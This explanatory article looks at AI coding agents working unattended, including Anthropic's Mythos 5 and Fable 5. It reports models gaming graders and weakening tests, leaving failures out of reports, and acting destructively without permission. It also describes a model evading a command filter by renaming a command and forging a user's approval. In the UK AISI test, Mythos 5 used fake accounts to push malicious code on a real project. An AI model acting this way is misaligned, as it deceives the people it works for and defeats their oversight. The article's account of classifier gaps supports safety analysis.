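Anthropic also reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training, where automatic graders score its work. Anthropic found shortcuts similar to the weakened test, as it had with earlier models. The model sometimes chose an answer by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or found the reference solution in a project's Git history. It sometimes submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

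The model also occasionally thought about how to satisfy a grader in ways that went against the user's wishes, slightly more often than Opus 4.8 did. It almost never wrote these thoughts down, so Anthropic found them by examining the model's internal activity. They were most common in training tasks with easily exploited graders, and less common in ordinary use. A /goal run with a weak condition resembles those training tasks, so the risk may be higher there, although Anthropic didn't test /goal.

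The results on honesty are better. In one test, Anthropic asked models to summarize a transcript of coding work with obvious failures, such as failing tests. Some earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Digital Applied's analysis of the system card, puts the new model's rate at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than the new model. Anthropic cautions that these transcripts were shorter than ones with similar failures in real use, and that its tests of this kind are simple.

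Another test left answers where the model might find them, sometimes after telling it not to use the tools that would reveal them. Even when told to report any leaked answers it saw, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the relevant runs. Calling the use of leaked answers "cheating" made every Claude model less likely to mention it in the final explanation. A developer who wants an honest report may therefore do better to ask the agent to list any tests it changed than to warn it against cheating.

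Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. It cut off each session just before that point and had different models continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its actions tended to affect more, for example a shared database rather than local code. Anthropic considers such behaviour rare, flagging 1% to 2% of sessions. Its launch post described the model's overall misbehaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8, but the newer model was riskier in unattended coding.

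Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use also found cases in which the model got around restrictions. For example, after a filter blocked commands containing the word "git", the model gave the command another name. Once, it made up a message from the user approving a change to an experiment, then made the change. Anthropic found each of these kinds of behaviour in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. At a rate of 0.01%, a given kind would have about a 10% chance of occurring at least once in a run of 1,000 responses.

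### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of checking. The first allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and anything the user has already approved in the settings. The second allows edits to files inside the project. The third sends everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

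The classifier first quickly decides whether to allow or block an action, and is set to block if in doubt. If its first decision is to block, it checks the action again with more careful reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something harmful. It also doesn't see the results of commands, because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

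The user's wording therefore affects what the classifier blocks. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier should block attempts to upload the code. A vague request to clean up old branches doesn't authorise the agent to delete branches on a shared server. But auto mode would not catch the shop's weakened test, because the test file is inside the project and the edit never reaches the classifier.

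Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. It more often allowed actions it should have blocked, and the rate of these errors depended heavily on the test.

| Harmful or unauthorised actions | Number | Auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
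| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | not given | 7% |
| Unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 142 | 81% |

The first row is the most relevant to ordinary coding because the agent went too far in trying to help. It covers only 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it.

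The third and fourth rows come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In the study with paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose than developers working on their own code, but the decline still suggests that manual approval gives poor protection during a long run. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tried to get harmful actions past auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic used its findings to cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%.

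The last row comes from BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of a stress test with Sonnet 4.6 as the working model. The tasks put permitted and forbidden targets close together, which made them much harder to judge than typical work. Auto mode still missed 70% when the test counted only the kinds of action that go to the classifier. Unclear instructions are common in real projects, so the 17% figure may not hold there.

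In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says auto mode "doesn't catch 100% of things". Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar says it has to be "basically flawless" for Claude to run safely for long periods. By that standard, the published error rates are still too high for work where one wrong command could do serious damage.

After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, which would leave an overnight run waiting until morning. In non-interactive mode, it ends the run. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 5,000 actions would reach twenty blocks even if the agent did nothing wrong.

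### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The most serious known case involving this model happened in a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked Mythos 5 and other models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that UK AISI didn't tell the models to stay off the internet.

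In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The project didn't accept the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour.

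In October, UK AISI published a further investigation, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which says the case matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes a simulated recreation of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the exercise, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar but less prominent problems.

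Anthropic's independent analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out the same day and confirmed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%). It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about why. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have realised more often that they were in a test, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real work. OpenAI also disclosed in October that some of its agents had overstepped their instructions.

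The 21% rate doesn't apply to ordinary coding because the institute asked the model to break into a system, something few programmers request, and turned off safeguards that Fable 5 users have. Those safeguards cover cybersecurity requests and aren't designed to stop an agent from deleting the wrong branch or weakening a test, so the 886 everyday uses are a better guide to those risks.

After investigating separate incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic identified two recurring problems. The model dismissed evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said its system cards had already described milder forms of both. Such behaviour can also appear in ordinary work. Anthropic's rules required two approvals for code written by an agent. In one of the 886 uses, Claude followed a note it had saved earlier and tried to record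 the user as the author so that it would need only one approval, but a permission check stopped it.

The institute's findings also give developers a reason not to rely on an agent's own explanation of why an action is safe, since Mythos 5 gave such explanations for attacks on real people. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

### Ordinary precautions

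Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was a lack of monitoring. Most developers won't watch a coding agent all night, so they need to limit the damage it can do and make its mistakes easy to find.

Restricted permissions matter most for actions that nobody can undo. The shop's developer can give the agent a copy of the customer database, but not the password for the real one. Claude Code's cloud sessions can also let the agent use an outside service without seeing the password. Some developers turn off all permission checks, but Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns against doing so outside an isolated environment. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that a person review Claude's actions, even in auto mode.

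Version control lets the developer reverse the agent's changes to the code. Before leaving, the developer can commit the project to Git and give the agent its own branch. The agent shouldn't be able to overwrite the shared copy, because it could erase the version the developer needs to restore. In the morning, the developer can list the changes to the test folder first, so that one weakened test isn't lost among changes to, say, 400 program files.

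Boundaries work best when they name specific actions. "Don't change any test, add libraries or push to the shared server" is easier to follow and check than "be careful". Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 that if the user only describes a problem, it should report what it finds and wait before fixing anything. It also suggests having the model check that the evidence supports restarting or deleting something before it does so, because an error that looks familiar may have a different cause.

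Finally, someone or something other than the original agent should check the work. A subagent with an empty context can compare the code with the original request, but it may make the same mistakes if it uses the same model. The developer should also run the original tests from a copy the agent couldn't edit. In the shop's case, the discount test would fail again, showing $9.00 instead of the expected $8.99.

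## The Claude Code team's claim: from checking work to setting goals

On 9 June 2026, the day Fable 5 came out, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team wrote on X that the model had changed the team's daily work. "We used to verify that Claude did the work right," Shihipar wrote, but now "we verify that it's doing the right work." *How Claude Mythos and Fable Are Changing Development*, an article by the consultancy Unimon, quotes the posts and describes them as personal and promotional. The word "micromanaging", sometimes attached to the claim, isn't in either sentence and seems to come from a news summary.

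Software engineers have long separated these two kinds of checking. Verification means checking whether a program does what its specification requires, and validation means checking whether the specification describes what people need. Shihipar claims that people need to do much less verification with Fable 5 and can spend their time on validation.

Anthropic's *Working with Autonomous Agents* (2026), which advertises a webinar, lists three changes in how the Claude Code team works. Developers treat Claude as a "thought partner", give it goals along with ways to check whether they have been met, and attempt more ambitious, open-ended problems.

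Being a thought partner means Claude joins in before anyone has decided what to build. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a data scientist at the company who had an idea for a dashboard before the team knew what it should show. Fable 5 read the team's usage data, found which problems had gone unnoticed for weeks, and ranked the measurements that would have revealed them sooner. The conversation ended with a shortlist and a clickable prototype.

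Rewrites are the clearest example of the call for greater ambition. Experienced programmers used to warn against them, but Shihipar told Willison that they are now a good idea if the project has a good test suite, citing the Bun port. Nobody remembers every branch of an old program, so the code may be the only full record of what it should do.

### One feature built in two ways

Suppose the shop wants to let customers return part of an order. Working step by step, the developer designs the feature alone, then asks Claude to add a table for returns and reads the edit. Next, the developer asks for a function that calculates the refund, sees that it refunds the full price of a discounted item, and has Claude correct it. The developer then prompts Claude separately for a test, a button on the order page and an email to the customer, and checks each one. The developer catches the discount mistake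 within a minute but spends the whole afternoon at the keyboard.

When working with a goal, the developer first explains the aim and the reason for it, which is that the shop's staff calculate partial refunds by hand and often get them wrong. The developer asks Claude to read the existing code and then ask questions one at a time, starting with those whose answers would change the design.

Claude finds that the shop's 10% discount applies only to orders over $50, and asks what should happen when a return takes an order below that amount. Suppose a customer paid $54 for three $20 items. If the customer returns one, the shop could refund $18, the item's discounted price, or $14, because the two remaining items cost $40 without the discount. The developer hadn't thought of this and asks the shop's owner, who chooses $18.

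That case and a dozen others become tests. Claude works under /goal until they all pass. It is told not to change the tests and keeps a list of any decisions it has to make. In the evening, the developer reads the list, tries a few returns on a copy of the shop, and reads the code that pays out money.

Claude could program either refund without errors. Reading the code line by line would show that it subtracts correctly, but not which amount the owner wants to pay. But the goal-based method gets the refund right only because the question came up. If Claude had chosen $14 without asking and written tests that expected $14, every test would have passed and the shop would have underpaid its customers.

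### What users haven't made clear

Shihipar develops this point in Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), comparing the user's prompt and instructions to a map, and the real codebase with its constraints to the territory. Where the map is blank, Claude has to guess what the user wants. Shihipar calls these gaps unknowns, and Claude meets more of them in longer jobs. Shihipar writes that Fable is the first model where the user's ability to clarify them limits the quality of the work.

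| Kind | What it covers | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | What the user puts in the prompt | Customers can return single items |
| Known unknowns | Questions the user knows are open | Whether to refund postage |
| Unknown knowns | Things too obvious to write down | Refunds go back to the card the customer used |
| Unknown unknowns | Things the user hasn't considered | The discount when an order falls below $50 |

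The guide suggests a different remedy for each gap. An interview settles the questions the user knows about. Prototypes help with unwritten preferences, because people often recognise what they want only when they see it. Shihipar asks for four very different designs and reacts to them. Claude can also make a "blind spot pass", a search of the code for problems the user hasn't considered. Existing code, even in another programming language, is the best way to show Claude a behaviour that is hard to describe.

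Some unknowns turn up only during the run. When one does, Shihipar has Claude choose the cautious option, record it in a notes file as a deviation from the plan, and carry on. Afterwards Claude explains the change and quizzes Shihipar on it. Shihipar merges the code only after getting every answer right.

More detail in a prompt doesn't always help. According to the guide, Claude follows very specific instructions even when it would do better to change course. When instructions are vague, it fills the gaps with standard industry practice, which may not suit the project. Trail of Bits ran into both problems when it wrote goals for Codex.

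The argument fits some of the failures at other companies. For example, when Fable 5 spent a night on ten disappointing tabs, its work exposed gaps in the developer's specifications. But the argument doesn't fit Bun's regressions. The original program left little doubt about what Sumner wanted, and most of the regressions came from lines that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently.

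The guide says that when a long task comes back wrong, the user probably needs to spend more time on their unknowns. That can be useful advice, but the claim is hard to disprove because after any failure the user can find something the prompt left out. It also tends to move responsibility from the model to its user.

Finding an unknown doesn't always give users the knowledge to settle it, and they need that knowledge to recognise "the right work" when they check for it. Shihipar used Claude Code to edit Fable's launch video, thought the colours looked muted, and asked for several versions to choose from. Shihipar then realised that choosing required knowing what good colour grading looked like, and had Claude teach the subject first.

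### Shorter standing instructions

The team applied similar thinking when it cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models. Anthropic says staff transcripts contained conflicting instructions within a single request. One might call for documentation where appropriate while another banned comments. Claude could usually work out what the user meant, but it had to think through the conflict.

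The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, and to keep any comment to one short line. This made sense for older models, whose comments were often wrong, but it was a bad rule for complicated code. The new prompt tells Claude to match the surrounding code in its comments, names and style. The team also removed examples of how to use tools, because newer models tended to follow them too closely.

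The rules about checking work also changed. Cat Wu, Shihipar's colleague, told Willison that the old prompt required Claude to verify every change to an app's user interface, which wastes time when a user only wants to replace one piece of text. The new prompt explains why Claude should run the app after larger changes. Wu immediately found fault with this version too, because it doesn't define a large change.

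Anthropic measured no loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. This is good evidence that the newer models didn't need the deleted text for those tasks, but it doesn't show that their work got better. The team made the same cut for Opus 4.8, while older models still get the full prompt.

Users can write shorter instructions without specifying less in total. Anthropic suggests putting requirements in other forms, such as a detailed test suite, a function from another codebase, or a rubric (a list of criteria) for a separate agent to apply. Its later prompting guides recommend adding instructions for unattended runs. The team has mostly removed rules about how to write code, but the description of what the code must do may need to be longer than before.

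### How the team reviews its own code

In July, Willison asked Wu and Shihipar whether a person reviews every line of Claude Code that goes to users. The answer was no, but code owners must approve any pull request (a proposed code change) that touches important areas, such as the system prompt. An automated reviewer also reads every pull request and often does most of the reviewing. In what Wu calls the outer layers of the product, it is increasingly the only reviewer.

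Wu says it took more than six months to get there. At first, people reviewed everything. Once the automated reviewer was catching all the problems in changes to certain files, the team stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, engineers find the pull requests that caused it and add them to the reviewer's test cases, so that later versions must catch the same faults. Wu says the team is working towards a world "where humans don't need to be in the loop".

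Much of the new code comes from Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in Slack. A team can tell it to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each, and notify the engineer who last changed that part of the code. Wu says the internal version lands 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests, meaning those changes become part of the product.

The 65% is measured in pull requests, so a three-line bug fix counts as much as a new feature. Wu also says Claude Code is still the best place for the most complex tasks, in which a developer goes back and forth with the agent. This fits poorly with the claim about goals, because the team seems to stay most involved in the hardest work and delegate small, frequent jobs most fully.

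The team has a strong test of whether it is building the right thing. It releases each feature to Anthropic's staff first, and to the public only if enough staff keep using it. A company whose employees don't use its product can't copy this. Claude can also run and test Claude Code by itself in an environment the team built for this, and many projects have no such environment. Neither Wu nor Shihipar gave figures for faults before and after people stopped reviewing the outer layers, so outsiders can't tell whether quality declined.

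Base44 has switched to setting goals for Fable 5. In Anthropic's customer story, a Base44 employee named Orlev compares the model to a senior engineer, who needs only the goal and the reason, rather than a junior one, who needs every step spelled out. Orlev's team still reviews, tests and approves the model's code before it goes to users.

### Who makes the decisions

The Claude Code team is small and unusual, so data from ordinary users better shows whether developers in general now work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

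Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each transcript and list the meaningful decisions. The model sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. It then judged whether the user or Claude had made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

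That division fits the idea of people setting goals while Claude works out how to meet them. But every session took place before Fable 5 came out, so the model can't have caused the division. Anthropic gives the split as an average for the whole period, which doesn't show whether it was changing. The study also measures who makes decisions rather than who checks the work, and a developer can let Claude choose every command and still read every line it writes.

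Most of these sessions were also short. A typical one had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions from Claude. Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt in 2% of sessions (roughly 8,000) and more than 500 in only one session in 2,300 (about 170). The study leaves out runs that a script starts with no user present, so it misses many of the long unattended ones.

Users who knew more about their task had more success. Anthropic used a model to rate each user's expertise in the task, regardless of job title. Claude took about five actions per prompt from a novice and twelve per prompt from an expert. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session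 ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the others.

In sessions that produced code, software professionals had a verified success rate of 34%, only slightly above the 29% for everyone else. Both results suggest that understanding the problem matters more than being a programmer, which supports Shihipar's argument about unknowns. They are weaker evidence than the number of sessions implies, because the expertise ratings and the outcomes came from the same transcripts. One sign of a novice was that Claude had to correct the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert.

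The blog Sensemaker cautions that the study is product telemetry from the company that sells the product, not a neutral survey of the labour market. But it records what people did, which is an advantage because studies that ask developers about their own work have a poor record, as METR found.

### Whether developers get more done

METR's first trial, in early 2025, found that developers got less done in the same time when they could use AI, whereas they should get more done if they no longer have to check each step. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the abstract. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

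Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. Anyone who reports a change in their own productivity, including members of the Claude Code team, could be making the same mistake.

The tools in that trial needed much closer supervision than Fable 5 does. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

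METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a task took, because they did other things while they waited. The trial was therefore weakest at measuring the way of working that the Claude Code team recommends.

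*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for larger gains within the same data. AI saved 6% of developers' time overall and 12% on tasks they had expected it to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. These savings are still modest, although no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

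People's own estimates are much higher. The 349 technical workers METR (2026) surveyed between February and April reported a median speed gain of three times. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR suggests that AI leads people to take on tasks that have become quick but don't matter much, such as building a dashboard they could have done without. METR employees, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed gains of at least ten times on two or more questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

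Shihipar makes a similar distinction in the conference talk *A Field Guide to Fable*, saying that building things faster is not the same as producing something of value, which still takes many attempts. For the same reason, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and a rival tool, separates what developers report from what they ship.

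Even careful studies are hard to combine. Wittig (2026) reviewed the research in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes, while a single study typically uses five. Wittig concludes that coding assistants can help, but the evidence doesn't support any simple claim that applies everywhere. METR's pilot with Fable 5 gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best, but it had no group working without AI.

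### Review as the new bottleneck

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of a company making this kind of change. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used AI mostly through Cursor at first and mostly through Claude Code later.

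He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and controlled for general trends using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, then kept growing with use. The company nearly reached its target in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the added pull requests were larger than before. The gains were concentrated in newer projects and almost absent from old ones.

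These are among the largest gains any field study has found, but the exact size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it. The company also did not limit AI spending, and the researchers consider its results closer to an upper bound than an industry average.

The extra work fell to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging.

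Earlier data supports the same conclusion about workload but is less reassuring about quality. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 figures from the analytics company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request grew by 154%. Together, those figures would mean about five times as much changed code. Review time rose by 91% and the number of bugs by 9%. The commentator Dubach adds that DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, linked AI adoption to faster delivery but also to greater instability.

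Engineers disagree about how involved people should be. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that believes slow human review is keeping companies from the promised gains, and another that wants people involved and accountable at every step. Some companies, including OpenAI, have built software "factories" with almost no human involvement. The Claude Code team takes a middle position, keeping people involved in critical code but not in the rest.

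Its defence of automated review gets some support from the flat reversal rate at He and colleagues' company. But a company reverses a change only when someone notices a fault, and a codebase can get steadily harder to work on before anything breaks. The data also cover well under a year after automated review took over.

Public projects have moved in the other direction, toward more review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of the projects that accepted pull requests from agents in May 2025 merged all of them without review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to 13%. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests get merged faster than people's, but that those from four of the five agents in the study drew more comments. Volunteers who maintain a public project often know little about the person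 or agent sending them code, so they have more reason to check it than a company's own staff do. Still, developers had not generally stopped checking agents' work by early 2026.

### Understanding, skill and loss

A developer who reads every edit also learns how the program works. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when developers don't read every edit. They had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that their understanding would be tested afterward.

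Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. They then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code, which researchers conventionally call a large difference. In the last part, everyone had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it earlier did only slightly better, because they started with more complete code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, the chatbot group did better.

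Students who pasted in the instructions and automatically accepted the agent's edits understood the least. With the agent, beginners understood less of their code than more skilled students did, but the code they submitted was just as accurate, so a manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told the two groups apart.

The experiment tested students on a small task with GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, so the size of the effect may be different for professionals using Fable 5. The direction is probably the same, because someone who sleeps through a run sees even less of the work than someone who accepts edits without reading them.

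Shihipar's quiz before merging is meant to address this problem. None of the students took one, so the experiment doesn't show whether it works. Claude writes both the code and the questions, so if it wrongly treats returns as never affecting the discount, its quiz will teach the developer the same mistake. Studying a report and passing a quiz on it also take up some of the time the developer saves by not reading the code.

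The longer-term concern is skill. He and his colleagues cite evidence that the ability to evaluate and debug AI's output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and other evidence that long reliance on AI erodes skills. Most of today's code owners learned by writing and debugging code themselves. If beginners do much less of that, a company could run short of people able to review its critical code.

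Wu replies that the job now calls for different abilities, and that engineers should develop a better sense of what is worth building, because turning an idea into a product can take a week instead of six months to a year. Wu makes an exception for infrastructure, where the details still matter a great deal. Anthropic's session data gives this view some support, since people outside software did nearly as well as professionals. But most of those sessions were short, and the study couldn't track what happened to the code afterwards.

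Shihipar talks about grief at no longer writing code by hand or holding a whole program in mind, and suggests taking on more ambitious work. As an example, Shihipar says Sumner had a lot of fun writing Bun's original code by hand, and again porting it with Claude. This advice may not comfort a programmer whose employer wants the same product from fewer people.

### Where the checking went

Anthropic earns more when developers leave Claude running for longer, so the team has an interest in telling them that they can. But the team also builds Claude Code with Claude and has to deal with the faults itself. Its account of its own work is therefore credible, though it is less reliable as a guide to how Claude performs for other developers.

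Its practice shows that most of the checking still happens, but at other times and often by other means.

| What needs checking | Working step by step | Working with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code run? | The developer tries it after each edit | The agent runs the tests throughout |
| Is the code sound? | The developer reads each edit | An automated reviewer reads it, and a code owner reads critical parts |
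| Is it what people want? | The developer notices problems along the way | The developer settles questions beforehand and reads the notes afterwards |
| Do the tests describe the right result? | The developer often knows from writing the code | Someone has to check before the run |

In the returns example, the developer can read thirteen tests in a few minutes, while the code behind them might take an hour. But relying on the tests also makes each mistake in them more harmful, because the agent will work all night to satisfy a wrong test. Unimon argues more generally that a more capable agent with the wrong objective gets further in the wrong direction before anyone notices.

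People also still have to check that Claude "did the work right". Anthropic's own staff received false reports of finished work, and even a perfectly clear goal would not have prevented them.

Shihipar's "used to" and "now" also make the change look more sudden than it was. By Wu's account, the move to automated review began around the start of 2026 or earlier, months before Fable 5 came out. At He and colleagues' company, automated review overtook human review when the newest Claude model was Opus 4.6 or an earlier one. Fable 5 let developers hand over longer jobs, but some companies had already spent months building the reviewers, tests and habits that made this reasonable.
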